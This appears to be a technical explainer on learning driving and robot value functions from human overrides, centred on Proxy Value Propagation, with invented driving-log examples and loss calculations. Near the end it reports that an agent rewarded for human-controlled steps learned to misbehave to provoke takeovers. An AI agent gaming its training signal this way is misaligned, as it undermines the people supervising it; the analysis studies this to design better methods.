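# Learning Value Functions from Human Overrides in Reinforcement Learning

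## What a human override records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Usually, the environment returns a numerical reward after every action, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A person can also guide the agent by watching it and taking control when it errs. The person's action then replaces the agent's for one or more steps, which is called an override (also an intervention or takeover). Researchers in driving and robotics have built several methods that learn from overrides without any reward. Some of these methods use the overrides to fit a value function, a learned score for how good each action is in each situation.

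### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which for a car might include the speed, the heading and the distance to each edge of the road. The agent then takes an action a, such as setting the steering angle and throttle, and receives a reward r and a next state s′. The policy π is the rule that maps states to actions. It can be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same state, or stochastic, drawing the action from a probability distribution.

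The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

The value function Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It obeys a relation, the Bellman equation, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, write in essentially this form:

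Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the policy's action in s′ and E is the average over possible outcomes.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the equation into a training rule. After a step from s to s′, the algorithm computes a target, y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards y, usually by reducing the squared difference between them. The target itself contains an estimate, so early in training it is partly a guess. But it lets the agent use what it has learned about s′ to update its estimate for s, and over many updates a reward comes to affect the values of the steps that led to it. Errors spread in the same way, and Fujimoto and colleagues show that small mistakes in each update can accumulate into badly inflated values. Training can also be unstable, because the target is computed from the network's own weights and changes whenever they do. The standard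 remedy is to compute Q(s′, a′) with a target network, a second copy of Q whose weights lag behind the first.

A replay buffer stores past transitions, each a tuple (s, a, r, s′), and training draws random batches from it. The stored actions need not come from the current policy or even from the agent, so the agent can also train on steps that a human controlled.

An agent with only a few possible actions can compute Q for each and take the action with the highest value. Steering is continuous, so the agent can't compute Q for every possible action. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor outputs an action and is trained to adjust it in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. Setting the critic's estimates is therefore a way to control the agent's behaviour.

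The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the TD target as the learning target of deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate Q) and TD critics as the core of actor-critic methods. Murphy (2024) covers the same material at book length in *Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why do without a reward

Everything above assumes a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. A competent driver, for example, overtakes, yields, brakes in emergencies and negotiates with other cars. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, consider it intractable to design by hand a reward that produces all of these skills.

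People do write reward functions for driving, and *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the default one in MetaDrive, a driving simulator common in this research. It adds up metres of forward progress (weight 1), speed as a fraction of the maximum (weight 0.1) and a collision term (weight 5). Reaching the destination earns +10 and leaving the road earns −5. If the collision term is a penalty, as it is surely meant to be, a crash cancels the reward for only a few metres of forward travel. An agent that maximises the formula acts on that trade-off, which no driver would accept.

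Peng and colleagues conclude that the reward is dispensable, because designers want behaviour that people approve of, and the best evidence of what people approve of is how they behave. Their agents never see the task's own metrics, such as the success rate, which are used only to evaluate the finished policy. Safety is a second reason to involve a person, because an agent learning by trial and error on a road would make dangerous mistakes.

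Learning from overrides moves work from the engineer who would have written the reward to the person who has to watch the agent. Without the reward term r, Q = 0 everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation, so the values of Q have to come from some other source.

### The takeover set-up

DAgger, an older algorithm that uses a live expert, has the agent visit states and the expert label each one with the action they would have taken. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second robot task at 20 commands a second needs 600 labels for every attempt. The labels may also be poor because people steer by feedback, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger*. A driver whose inputs never reach the car gets no feedback. If the inputs reach it only intermittently, the driver experiences something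 like a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect.

Their alternative lets the human decide when to switch control. The agent drives until the person sees it entering an unsafe region. The person then takes over, drives without interruption until the car is safe again, and hands back control. In their test vehicle, the expert took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Mandlekar and colleagues built a version for simulated robot arms, where a remote operator holds down a smartphone button and moves the phone to move the arm.

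Write a_n for the action the agent proposes, a_h for the human action, and I(s, a_n) for an indicator that equals 1 when the person overrides and 0 otherwise. The action that reaches the environment is then

I(s, a_n) · a_h + (1 − I(s, a_n)) · a_n.

The rule that generates the training data, the behaviour policy π_b, is therefore a mixture of two drivers. For a deterministic agent μ_n, Peng and colleagues write it as

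π_b(a | s) = (1 − I(s, μ_n(s))) δ(a − μ_n(s)) + I(s, μ_n(s)) π_h(a | s).

Here π_h is the human's policy, and δ puts all the probability on the agent's chosen action. The system executes the agent's action when I is 0 and the human's when I is 1. Li and colleagues give a version for a stochastic agent, in which the human's share of the driving in a state equals the probability that the agent samples an action the human would reject.

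The data describe the agent and the human together, so a state near the edge of the road that is harmless while a person is ready to take over may be dangerous without one. The notation I(s, a_n) also suggests that the person inspects the agent's proposed action before deciding whether to override it, which people can rarely do at driving speed. *MILE*, by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models the decision more realistically: the person compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and steps in if the difference is worth the effort. Kelly and colleagues let the switch to human control depend on the state alone. An override therefore shows that the person disliked how the situation was developing, which is weaker evidence about a_n than a judgment of that exact action would be.

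### Four kinds of evidence

Peng and colleagues use two buffers. The agent buffer stores steps the agent took without intervention as (s, a_n, s′). The human buffer stores overridden steps as (s, a_n, a_h, s′), which include a_n because the agent's network keeps proposing actions while the person drives. Li and colleagues use a single buffer and attach the indicator I to every step. Neither method stores an environment reward. Methods differ mostly in how much they use each part of this record.

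The human action is the most direct evidence. The person chose and executed it, and the log contains what happened next. But it isn't necessarily a good action. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to stay out of that situation rather than to slam on the brakes.

An overridden action is negative evidence, but that evidence gets weaker as a takeover continues. At the first overridden step, the agent was plausibly about to do something bad. A second later, the log still records the agent's proposed actions, but the person is steering and watching the road rather than judging them.

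The timing of a takeover is also informative. Luo and colleagues argue that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, so the timing may be reliable even when the human's action is not. Their method, RLIF, derives its reward signal from the timing alone. Mandlekar and colleagues find that operators tend to step in where a task demands precision, such as when a robot arm has to fit a pod into a coffee machine. The mistake may also occur some time before the takeover. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues therefore mark the last stretch of the agent's own driving as bad. The designer can also mark the start of the human's recovery as bad, because the person may have taken over in a poor position. The designer has to choose how long these stretches are.

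At all remaining steps, the person chooses not to intervene, and as the agent improves, these become nearly all of the steps. Peng and colleagues take this choice to mean that the agent's action matches the person's preferences. Spencer and colleagues infer only that the action was good enough, though the person might have done something else. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the threshold for intervening also depends on how much effort it takes, so people let mediocre actions pass when the interface is awkward. Spencer and colleagues' interpretation seems safer, but even it assumes that the person was paying attention, and the log looks the same if they were distracted.

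### The overridden action has no next state

TD learning requires the state that an action led to. When the agent proposes a_n in state s and the person executes a_h instead, the buffer stores the car's transition from s to s′ under a_h. It contains no next state for a_n because a_n was never executed.

The human buffer stores the agent's action a_n and the next state s′ in the same tuple, but s′ results from the human's action a_h. An algorithm that treated (s, a_n, s′) as a transition would credit the agent's mistake with the outcome of the human's correction. The resulting value would be more wrong when the mistake was worse or the correction was better.

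Peng and colleagues note that learning the true next state would require executing the action the person had just prevented, which is not feasible on a real road. A simulator that can rewind would allow it, but the method would then work only in simulators. A learned model of the car's dynamics could predict the next state, but would introduce its own errors.

Most of the methods are shaped by the lack of a next state for the overridden action a_n. Without one, an ordinary TD target for a_n cannot be computed, so a method that lowers the value of a_n has to do it another way. Peng and colleagues' Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) assigns a_n a fixed low value directly. RLIF instead penalizes the step before the takeover, which has a next state because the environment executed it.

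### What imitation methods do with the same data

One can also use the log without a value function, through imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. HG-DAgger, a method by Kelly and colleagues, keeps only the steps during which the human had control, adds them to a growing data set and retrains the policy on it. Their driving experiments started with 10,000 expert labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Spencer and colleagues object that a policy trained this way learns to recover from trouble but not to avoid it.

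Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), from Mandlekar and colleagues, copies the agent's unhindered steps as well as the human's, but draws equal numbers of each for every training batch. Human steps are usually scarcer, so each one counts for more. The agent's steps keep the new policy close to the old one so that it does not develop new mistakes. Li and colleagues list IWR among the methods that ignore the agent's free driving, but its loss function includes it. The weighting improved results on a simulated task of threading a rod through a ring, where IWR succeeded 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 per cent for HG-DAgger and 74.7 per cent for a version that pooled all the steps without rebalancing. When the researchers retrained IWR on the data collected for HG-DAgger, it again reached 87.3 per cent, so better data cannot explain the gap. These figures come from one operator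 and three training runs per method, but IWR also came out ahead on a coffee-machine task with three operators, by 87.5 to 69.6 per cent.

Neither method learns from the overridden action. IWR can raise the probability of the human's action, but it has no term that lowers the probability of the action the human prevented, an omission that Peng and colleagues single out. It even trains the policy to imitate the agent's last few steps before a takeover, which are the most likely to contain the mistake. Both methods also treat each step separately, so neither can penalize an action for its consequences several steps later. A value function can in principle penalize both the overridden action and earlier actions that led to trouble.

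### A driving log

A short invented log illustrates these ideas. The car is drifting towards the right-hand edge of the road. Each action is a pair (steering, throttle), where positive steering turns the car right and negative steering turns it left. The discount factor is 0.99.

| State | Agent's proposal | Human action | Executed action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | a0 | none | a0 | s1 |
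| s1 | a1 | none | a1 | s2 |
| s2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | s3 |
| s3 | (−0.55, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | s4 |
| s4 | the agent has control again | none | the agent's own action | not yet known |

The steps from s0 and s1 go into the agent buffer, and those from s2 and s3 go into the human buffer. In s2, the agent proposes (0.6, 0.8), which would steer further right, but the person steers left. The person's action takes the car to s3, and we don't know where the agent's action would have taken it.

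At s3 the person is still driving, so the log marks the agent's proposal, (−0.55, 0.8), as overridden, even though it is almost exactly what the person did. A method that treats every overridden action as a mistake will lower the value of this action while raising the value of a nearly identical one. Conversely, no one objected to a1 at the time, so it sits in the agent buffer as an action that passed, even though it brought the car to s2, where the person felt the need to grab the wheel.

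## Fixed target values for the human action and the overridden action

For every overridden step, PVP fits the value of the human action to +1 and the value of the overridden action to −1. Neither target requires a next state, which is never observed for the overridden action because it isn't executed.

### One training update

Peng and colleagues define the label loss as

J_PV = E[ ((Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²) · I(s, a_n) ],

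where E averages over steps drawn from the human buffer. The indicator I restricts the loss to overridden steps, so an action that the person let pass gets no label.

In the driving experiments, PVP makes one update after every simulation step. It draws half of each training batch from the human buffer and half from the agent buffer, so 50 of the 100 steps in a MetaDrive batch are overridden. For each of these 50, the critic computes the values of a_h and a_n in the same state, and the loss adds up their squared distances from the two targets. The update changes the critic's weights to reduce that sum. This loss does not use the next state s′, which PVP uses only in a separate TD loss that spreads the labels to other steps.

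The slope of the loss determines how strongly an update changes each value. It is 2(Q(s, a_h) − 1) for the human action and 2(Q(s, a_n) + 1) for the overridden action, so the correction is proportional to the value's distance from its target. For the human action, the slope is −2 at a value of 0, −1 at 0.5, −0.2 at 0.9, and 0 at 1. Above 1, the slope is positive, so the update lowers the value.

In state s2 of the driving log, the agent steers right and the person steers left. Suppose the critic starts with the wrong order, giving 0.1 to the human action and 0.3 to the agent's. For simplicity, treat the two values as table entries that training can change independently, with a step size of 0.1 and no TD loss. The values then change as follows.

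| Updates | Q(s2, a_h) | Q(s2, a_n) | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.71 | −0.57 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.86 | 0.03 |

Each update removes a fifth of the remaining error. The first update already gives the human action the highest value, and later updates only widen the gap. With a neural network, unlike a table, an update at s2 also changes the estimates for similar states and actions.

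*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) keeps both targets but makes the correction for a given error stronger when the critic's predicted distribution is narrower. The critic outputs a normal distribution for each action's value, with mean Q and standard deviation σ, and the labels are spikes at +1 for the human action and −1 for the overridden action. For the human action, the slope of the loss with respect to the mean is −(1 − Q)/σ². An error of 0.5 therefore produces a slope of size 0.5 when σ is 1, but 50 when σ is 0.1.

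### Labels are values, not returns

In PVP, a label of +1 means that a person took that action rather than another in that state. It is not a forecast of reward, because PVP has no reward to add up. The human action at s2 would get the same +1 whether the car went on to finish the route or crashed a minute later.

Unlike real returns, the labels are also inconsistent from one step to the next. The human actions at s2 and s3 both get +1. If the critic matched these labels exactly and the policy chose the human action at s3, the Bellman equation without a reward would give Q(s2, a_h) = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, which is 0.01 below the label. This difference is 1 − γ. It could be interpreted as a small reward for each step of human driving, but no designer chose it.

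The target values are useful for comparing actions within a state, but they do not predict how well the agent will drive. A value of 0.8, for example, does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reaching the destination. The target values are also not interchangeable with rewards of the same size. Peng and colleagues report that the policy failed to learn anything in a preliminary experiment that gave human actions a reward of +1.

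### The choice of +1 and −1

The human action has a positive target and the overridden action has a negative one. Zero is a natural neutral point because, without rewards, TD learning discounts a label's influence towards zero with each step away from the label. Targets of 2 and 0 would leave the same gap, but an overridden action would then score no worse than an action far from any takeover.

The targets also set a gap of 2 between the values of the two actions in every state, and they bound those values. The bound matters particularly with a gamepad, since Peng and colleagues observed that people tend to push the stick to its limits. The target for such an extreme action stays at 1 however often the action recurs in the human buffer. The bound is soft because the squared loss pulls an excessive value back toward the target instead of clipping it.

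The size of the targets is mostly arbitrary. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, write the same loss with targets of +B and −B, where B can be any positive constant. Multiplying the targets and all Q values by B multiplies both the label loss and the reward-free TD loss by B². The values of the best critic for targets of ±10 are therefore ten times those of the best critic for ±1, and in each state both critics give the highest value to the same action. B may still affect training speed, because a new network's outputs usually start near zero and must change more when B is large.

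The scale of B matters once training includes a term whose size does not depend on B. Peng, Liu and Zhou train the actor both to raise Q and to imitate the human action. Doubling B doubles the weight of the first aim but not the second, so the choice of B changes the balance between them.

An environment reward causes a larger problem. MetaDrive's default reward gives 1 per metre of progress, and the simulation runs at ten steps a second. A car travelling at 10 metres a second therefore receives about 1 per step, for a discounted return of roughly 100 over a long enough drive. A target of +1 would then pull the value of a good human action far below the return from ordinary driving. The target would not apply to the agent's unlabelled actions, which could end up with higher values than the human's.

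Peng and colleagues also tested PVP with the environment reward added. In MetaDrive, the agent still reached its destination in 75.5 per cent of runs, compared with 85.7 per cent without the reward. In CARLA, another driving simulator, the success rate was 46.7 per cent, compared with 73 per cent without the reward. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match human preferences. A mismatch in scale between the reward and the fixed target values could also explain the drop, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

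Nobody appears to have published a test of other target values. Peng and colleagues list a "Q Value Bound" of 1 for all four of their environments, and their ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component at a time) never vary it. Peng, Liu and Zhou introduce B as a free constant, then set it to 1. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* also uses +1 and −1. The nearest experiment is in *ROVE* (2026), a method that trains humanoid robots from interventions. It varies the timing of a penalty and the critic's number of lookahead steps, but not the size of the target values. The scaling argument gives some reason to expect that B matters little in plain PVP, but no reason to expect the same of making the positive and negative targets equal in size, which nobody seems to have tested either.

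### When the agent proposes nearly the same action

At s3 the two actions are nearly the same: the agent steers −0.55 and the human steers −0.6. PVP still labels the agent's action −1 and the human's +1. Peng and colleagues do not discuss such pairs, so the analysis below is derived from their loss.

Take the extreme case in which the two are the same action, with a single value q. The label loss becomes

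(q − 1)² + (q + 1)² = 2q² + 2.

The loss is lowest at q = 0, where it still equals 2 because no single value can match both labels. Its slope is 4q, so training pushes any value the action has learned towards zero. In the simplified table with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies q by 0.6. If earlier overrides had raised q to 0.9, five updates would reduce it to 0.07.

The two actions at s3 differ by only 0.05 in steering. A sufficiently flexible critic could still fit both labels, but its value would have to rise from −1 to +1 over that difference, a slope of 40. At s2, a slope of 1.7 is enough. If the critic is no steeper at s3 than at s2, its closest fit is about 0.04 for the human action and −0.04 for the agent's.

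A long takeover can produce many such pairs. At ten steps a second, five seconds of human driving yield 50 pairs. If we treat their states as one state, and the agent's proposal was clearly wrong in n pairs and matched the human action in the other m, then the human action has n + m labels of +1 and m labels of −1. The value that minimizes the squared loss is the average of these labels, n/(n + 2m). If the agent was wrong for the first second and right for the other four, n is 10 and m is 40, so the value is 10/90, or about 0.11. The correct action loses most of its credit because the agent learned to propose it before the person stopped driving.

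The damage is limited because clear mistakes keep their target of −1, so the correct action still ranks above them. The TD loss may also restore some of the correct action's value, since it pulls the value of the executed action towards that of the next state. Unlabeled actions pose a more serious risk. If the correct action has a value near zero, an erroneous estimate of 0.3 for an unlabeled action is enough to make the actor favor that action instead.

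Under PVP, a pair of identical actions erases what the critic had learned. The fixed targets cause this, not learning from pairs in general. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) also learns from pairs, but it trains the policy on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions. When the two actions are identical, that difference is always zero, so the pair has no effect on training.

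Some existing designs reduce the problem, mostly by accident:

- In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid-world tasks, the screen shows the agent's proposed action, and the released code, metadriverse's *pvp*, has a key for approving it. A person who agrees with the agent can approve the action instead of repeating it as an override. Peng and colleagues explain that this is impractical in the driving tasks, where people have no time to inspect each proposal.
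- In their simulation experiments, Peng, Liu and Zhou replace the human with a trained driving policy. It takes over only when the agent's action has a probability below 0.05 under its own action distribution. That rule should keep most near-identical pairs out of the human buffer, so success with this simulated expert says little about cancellation during human takeovers.
- The imitation term in their actor's loss rewards the human action directly. It can keep steering the actor towards −0.6 at s3 even if the critic's values there are flat.

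None of these is a deliberate filter. The PVP paper specifies no minimum distance between the two actions, and the README of the released code mentions none, though a README may omit such details. It would be simple to add a filter that drops the −1 label whenever the two actions are within some tolerance of each other. But the designer would have to choose the tolerance, and a steering difference that is trivial in a car park may matter at motorway speed.

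The bell curves of Li, Wang and colleagues would at least show the conflict in their standard deviation. A curve fitted to equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whereas consistent labels shrink the standard deviation towards zero. But the actor's update uses only the mean, so it still doesn't distinguish a disputed action from a neutral one.

Inconsistent human behaviour leads to the same cancellation. The FAQ in metadriverse's repository recommends consistent demonstrations to users whose MiniGrid experiments fail. Its author always moves around the room counterclockwise until reaching the door. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and has no memory, so different situations can look identical to it. If the person turned left in one of them and right in the other, "left" could be given a target of +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

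### Actions without a label, and overrides with equal weight

The labels at s2 fix the values of only two points in a continuous range of steering and throttle settings. Suppose the critic fits a straight line through them, so that steering x has the value −x/0.6. This gives −1 for the agent's 0.6 and +1 for the human's −0.6. If steering runs from −1 to 1, the line reaches 1.67 at full left lock, exceeding the soft bound of 1, which applies only where there are labels. An actor trained to maximise Q would then steer fully left, although nobody demonstrated that. The throttle was 0.8 in both actions, so the pair also contains no information about whether to slow down.

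In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) argue that when a method learns by comparing two actions, many different policies can satisfy the same comparison, including some that give substantial probability to bad actions. They count PVP among these methods. PVP fixes the values of the two actions rather than only ranking them, but the objection still applies because it leaves the values of all other actions free. Their method treats a correction as evidence for a set of acceptable actions and narrows that set as more corrections arrive.

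*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) provides some experimental support. On simulated manipulation tasks, a policy trained with a pairwise loss did worse than one that simply imitated the human's corrections. That loss constrained only the order of the two actions, and each action was a chunk of movement, so the result is at most weak evidence about PVP.

PVP is partly protected because training continues while the person watches. If the actor drifts towards full left lock, the car swerves, the person takes over and PVP gives the swerve a target value of −1. Labels therefore accumulate in the regions that the actor visits, but each one requires another takeover, and in a real car it would also require a real swerve.

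The loss also gives every override the same weight. Peng and colleagues encouraged their five participants to intervene whenever the car seemed to be in danger, broke traffic rules, or did something they would not have done. A takeover that prevents a collision therefore produces the same labels, +1 and −1, as one that corrects a slightly unfamiliar driving style.

Takeovers differ only in how many steps they contribute. Steering the car back to a preferred lane position for five seconds adds 50 pairs to the human buffer, while braking for half a second to avoid a crash adds five. PVP samples the buffer without regard to severity, so the lane correction appears in training ten times as often as the emergency braking.

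Some actions get a label of −1 even though no human objected to them. Peng and colleagues advised participants to keep full control for the first one or two episodes before letting the agent drive. An untrained network proposes actions in the background during these episodes, and each proposal gets a −1 if the code records the episodes as human involvement, as the paper's description implies. A −1 is probably a fair guess for a random proposal.

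Even where the person did object, the action labelled −1 may not have caused the objection. *Q-OIL* (2026) uses real intervention data to compare the estimated value of the agent's action with that of the best available action. The ratio is nearly identical in states where people intervened and in states where they did not. People instead tended to intervene after several steps of stalled or declining progress. If this pattern also holds for driving, many actions labelled −1 were no worse than the ones people allowed.

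The +1 labels have a similar weakness at the start of a takeover. PVP assigns +1 to the human action from the first overridden step, when the operator is still adapting to the robot's position. In *ROVE*, counting this adaptation phase as part of the recovery reduced success at erasing a whiteboard from 65 to 50 per cent, with the critic's horizon held at 50 steps.

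## Spreading the labels to steps nobody corrected

The label loss trains the critic only on steps where the person had control, and these are usually a minority. In the MetaDrive experiment with a gamepad, Peng and colleagues report that the person controlled 7,400 of 40,000 steps. PVP spreads the labels to the other steps with a second loss, a TD loss without a reward, which pulls the value of each executed action towards the discounted value of the next step.

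### The full objective

The reward-free TD loss is

J_TD = E[ (Q(s, a) − γ Q̂(s′, a′))² ],

where a is the executed action, a′ is the next action and Q̂ is the target network, the lagging copy of the critic. PVP minimizes the sum of this loss and the label loss:

J = J_PV + J_TD.

The label loss J_PV draws only on the human buffer, while J_TD draws on both buffers. On an overridden step, the TD loss uses the human action, because that is the action that led to s′. The three kinds of action therefore get different treatment:

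| Action | Buffer | Label loss | TD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human action | human | pulls towards +1 | pulls towards γ Q̂(s′, a′) |
| Overridden action | human | pulls towards −1 | none |
| Agent's unhindered action | agent | none | pulls towards γ Q̂(s′, a′) |

Peng and colleagues regard the agent's uncorrected steps as acceptable to the person, but the loss doesn't reward a step for going uncorrected. The value of such a step depends only on the states it leads to.

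One could instead train the agent to imitate its own actions in the steps nobody corrected, as Spencer and colleagues do for the steps they judge good enough. Peng, Liu and Zhou argue against this because the designer would have to choose how many steps before a takeover to exclude, and because copying unreliable actions one at a time may compound their errors. TD learning needs no cut-off and uses the information in these steps about how the car moves.

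Without the labels, the critic would learn nothing useful from the TD loss, because the only bounded solution of the reward-free Bellman equation is zero everywhere. Let M be the largest absolute value in the table. Each value must equal 0.99 times the value of a later step, or an average of such values, so no absolute value can exceed 0.99M, which is possible only if M is 0. In an exact table, any value that remains non-zero must therefore come from a human label.

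A neural network fits its targets only approximately, and the TD loss can amplify the error. Suppose the critic persistently overshoots its target by 0.005 along a stretch of unlabelled steps. The overshoot also raises the next target, so the values settle where q = 0.99q + 0.005, which gives q = 0.5. An error of half a per cent of the label's size therefore produces a value half that of a human action. TD3, the actor-critic algorithm underlying PVP's driving experiments, guards against upward errors by training two critics and computing the target from the smaller of their estimates, as OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG* explains. This doesn't protect against values that are persistently too low.

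Other methods also spread corrections through TD learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* first fits the corrections with a margin loss, then trains on ordinary RL losses that spread the resulting values. This training also uses an imperfect reward, so values far from any correction reflect that reward as well as the person's corrections. In PVP, values that far from a correction should be close to zero.

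### How far and how fast a label spreads

A value of 1 becomes γ^k at a step k steps earlier. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.90 ten steps earlier and 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. MetaDrive and CARLA run at ten steps a second, so these are one second and ten seconds of driving. The version of PVP for the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V) uses the same discount factor at 30 steps a second, so ten seconds is 300 steps and the value falls to 0.05.

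The actor depends on differences in value between actions in the same state, and these may be small even when the values are large. If one action leads to a labelled state in ten steps and another in eleven, their values are 0.904 and 0.895. A small error in the critic could hide this gap of less than 0.01. By comparison, the values of the two labelled actions in an overridden state differ by 2.

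Spreading the labels also takes time. After every update, PVP moves the target network's weights 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic's, so the target network lags by about 200 updates on average. If a label had to travel back one step at a time, a hundred steps would take around 20,000 updates, or half of a MetaDrive run. In practice it should spread faster, because consecutive states are similar inputs to the network and an update to the value of one also changes the values of the others.

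The robot version by Peng, Liu and Zhou moves the target network by 5 per cent per update, cutting the average lag to about 20 updates. The faster rate seems necessary because the robot makes one update every 0.2 seconds and finishes training within 15 minutes, which allows at most 4,500 updates. For the MiniGrid tasks, Peng and colleagues keep the slower rate but make 32 updates per step.

### When the label and the TD target disagree

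A human action has two targets. The label loss pulls its value towards 1, while the TD loss pulls it towards y = γ Q̂(s′, a′). With equal weights, the critic minimizes

(Q − 1)² + (Q − y)²,

and the best fit is the midpoint, (1 + y)/2.

In the middle of a takeover, the next human action also has a value near 1. If the policy has learned to choose that action, y is about 0.99 and the best fit is 0.995. The best fit drops to 0.5 if the next state has a value of 0, which could happen when the person hands back control on a stretch of road far from any label. The person might also hand back control too early and have to take over again at the next step. If the policy still chooses the action that the person rejected there, y is about −0.99 and the critic's estimate for the earlier human action falls to 0.005, which is almost neutral, even though the person may have steered well.

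Low values at the end of a takeover fade quickly towards its start. Suppose the last human action has a value of 0.5 and the policy copies the human at each step. The best fits for the preceding human actions, going backwards, are 0.75, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.96. The midpoint can be written as

0.5 + 0.495 Q̂(s′, a′),

which is an ordinary TD target with a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.495. On overridden steps, the critic is therefore much more short-sighted than γ = 0.99 suggests.

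The compromise depends on how the code averages the two losses. If it averages the label loss over the human half of the batch and the TD loss over the whole batch, the label loss counts twice as much as the TD loss on each human step. The best fit is then (2 + y)/3, or 0.67 when y is 0. The overridden action has no TD target, so its value moves away from −1 only because the critic must also fit similar actions. The agent therefore usually still ranks the human action above the overridden one, since even a human action reduced to 0.005 is well above −1.

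### The step before the override

In the driving log, the agent takes a1 in state s1 and the car arrives in s2, where the person grabs the wheel. Action a1 has no label, so its value comes entirely from the TD target, which is 0.99 times the next value at s2. The human's left turn at s2 has a value of about +1 and the agent's right turn about −1, so the target for a1 depends on which turn's value the algorithm uses.

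Peng and colleagues write the next state's value as a maximum over actions. The best action at s2 is the human's left turn, so a1 gets about +0.99 and a0, one step earlier, gets about +0.98. An action that helped cause the takeover therefore gets nearly the same value as a human demonstration.

For MiniGrid, PVP extends DQN, which chooses among a few discrete actions and does compute this maximum. In every overridden state, the human's action has a high value, so the maximum never selects the −1. The low label can lower the value of an earlier step only indirectly, because the network tends to give similar inputs similar values.

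Steering is continuous, and the driving version extends TD3, which does not search for the maximum. Standard TD3 uses the value of the action chosen by a lagging copy of its own actor, with a little noise added, as OpenAI describes. If PVP keeps this rule, a1's target changes as the actor learns:

- While the actor still steers right at s2, the next value is about −1 and the target for a1 is about −0.99.
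- Once the actor steers straight ahead, the target is about 0, if the critic's values lie on a straight line between the two labels.
- When the actor has learned to steer left, the target is about +0.99.

The person has given no new evidence about a1 during this time. Its value rises because the agent has become better at recovering from the state a1 leads to. This makes some sense, since a drift towards the edge is less dangerous for a driver who can correct it. But the negative phase may be short, or may barely occur if the actor learns from the labels as quickly as the critic does. TD3 delays the actor somewhat by updating it less often than the critic.

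So PVP's final values do not penalize the step before an override, whereas RLIF gives that step a reward of −1. PVP's values can even rank a1 above a safer action. Suppose another action at s1 would have kept the car in its lane, and the nearest labelled state on that path was a hundred steps away. That action's value would be about 0.37, well below a1's 0.99.

Peng and colleagues met a similar problem when they gave human-controlled steps a reward of +1. The agent could collect more reward by misbehaving so that the person would take control. This incentive should be weaker in PVP, because its values stay near 1, while rewards of +1 can add up to a return of 100. PVP also gives a −1 to the mistake that triggers the takeover. Under PVP, the agent still has an incentive to reach states where people have already shown it what to do.

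Participants drove the opening episodes themselves, which probably helps here because ordinary driving in the middle of the lane should then get labels of +1 too. A safe action at s1 may lead to one of those labelled states instead of an unlabelled stretch. The person can also take over earlier next time, and if they do so at s1, a1 gets a −1 directly. Peng and colleagues do not report the learned values of steps just before takeovers, so it is unclear how often PVP prefers the wrong action there.

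*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stops credit from crossing this boundary at all. The paper trains robot policies that take camera images and written instructions, and records whether each attempt succeeds. If a person rescues the robot and the attempt succeeds, crediting every step would reinforce the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. The method therefore assigns the outcome only to the robot's own steps after the last intervention. In the log, a1 would get neither credit nor blame from the outcome.

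Their method raised success rates on three two-armed manipulation tasks from 36 to 92 per cent, 44 to 88 per cent, and 12 to 38 per cent. It also changed how the critic weights each step, and the comparisons with other methods do not isolate the effect of the boundary rule. PVP could not use the rule unchanged because it has no outcome to assign. The equivalent in PVP would be to remove the s1-to-s2 transition from the TD loss, which would leave a1 with no training target.

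TD learning also cannot spread labels to the states the car would have entered without the takeover, because the log contains no steps there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* extends the correction to such states. It predicts several future steps, assuming the agent repeats its action, then applies the same human preference in each predicted state. With this log, the method would train the policy to steer left in states even closer to the edge than s2. This approach depends on the prediction being accurate and on the correction still being right several steps later.

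### Success and failure have the same final value

When an episode ends, there is no next state to evaluate, so standard TD3 sets the next value to zero and the target for the last action is just its reward. PVP has no reward, so the target is zero whether the car reached its destination or left the road. In GTA V, Peng and colleagues end an episode on arrival, after a crash lasting more than five frames, or when time runs out, and the TD loss treats all three endings the same way.

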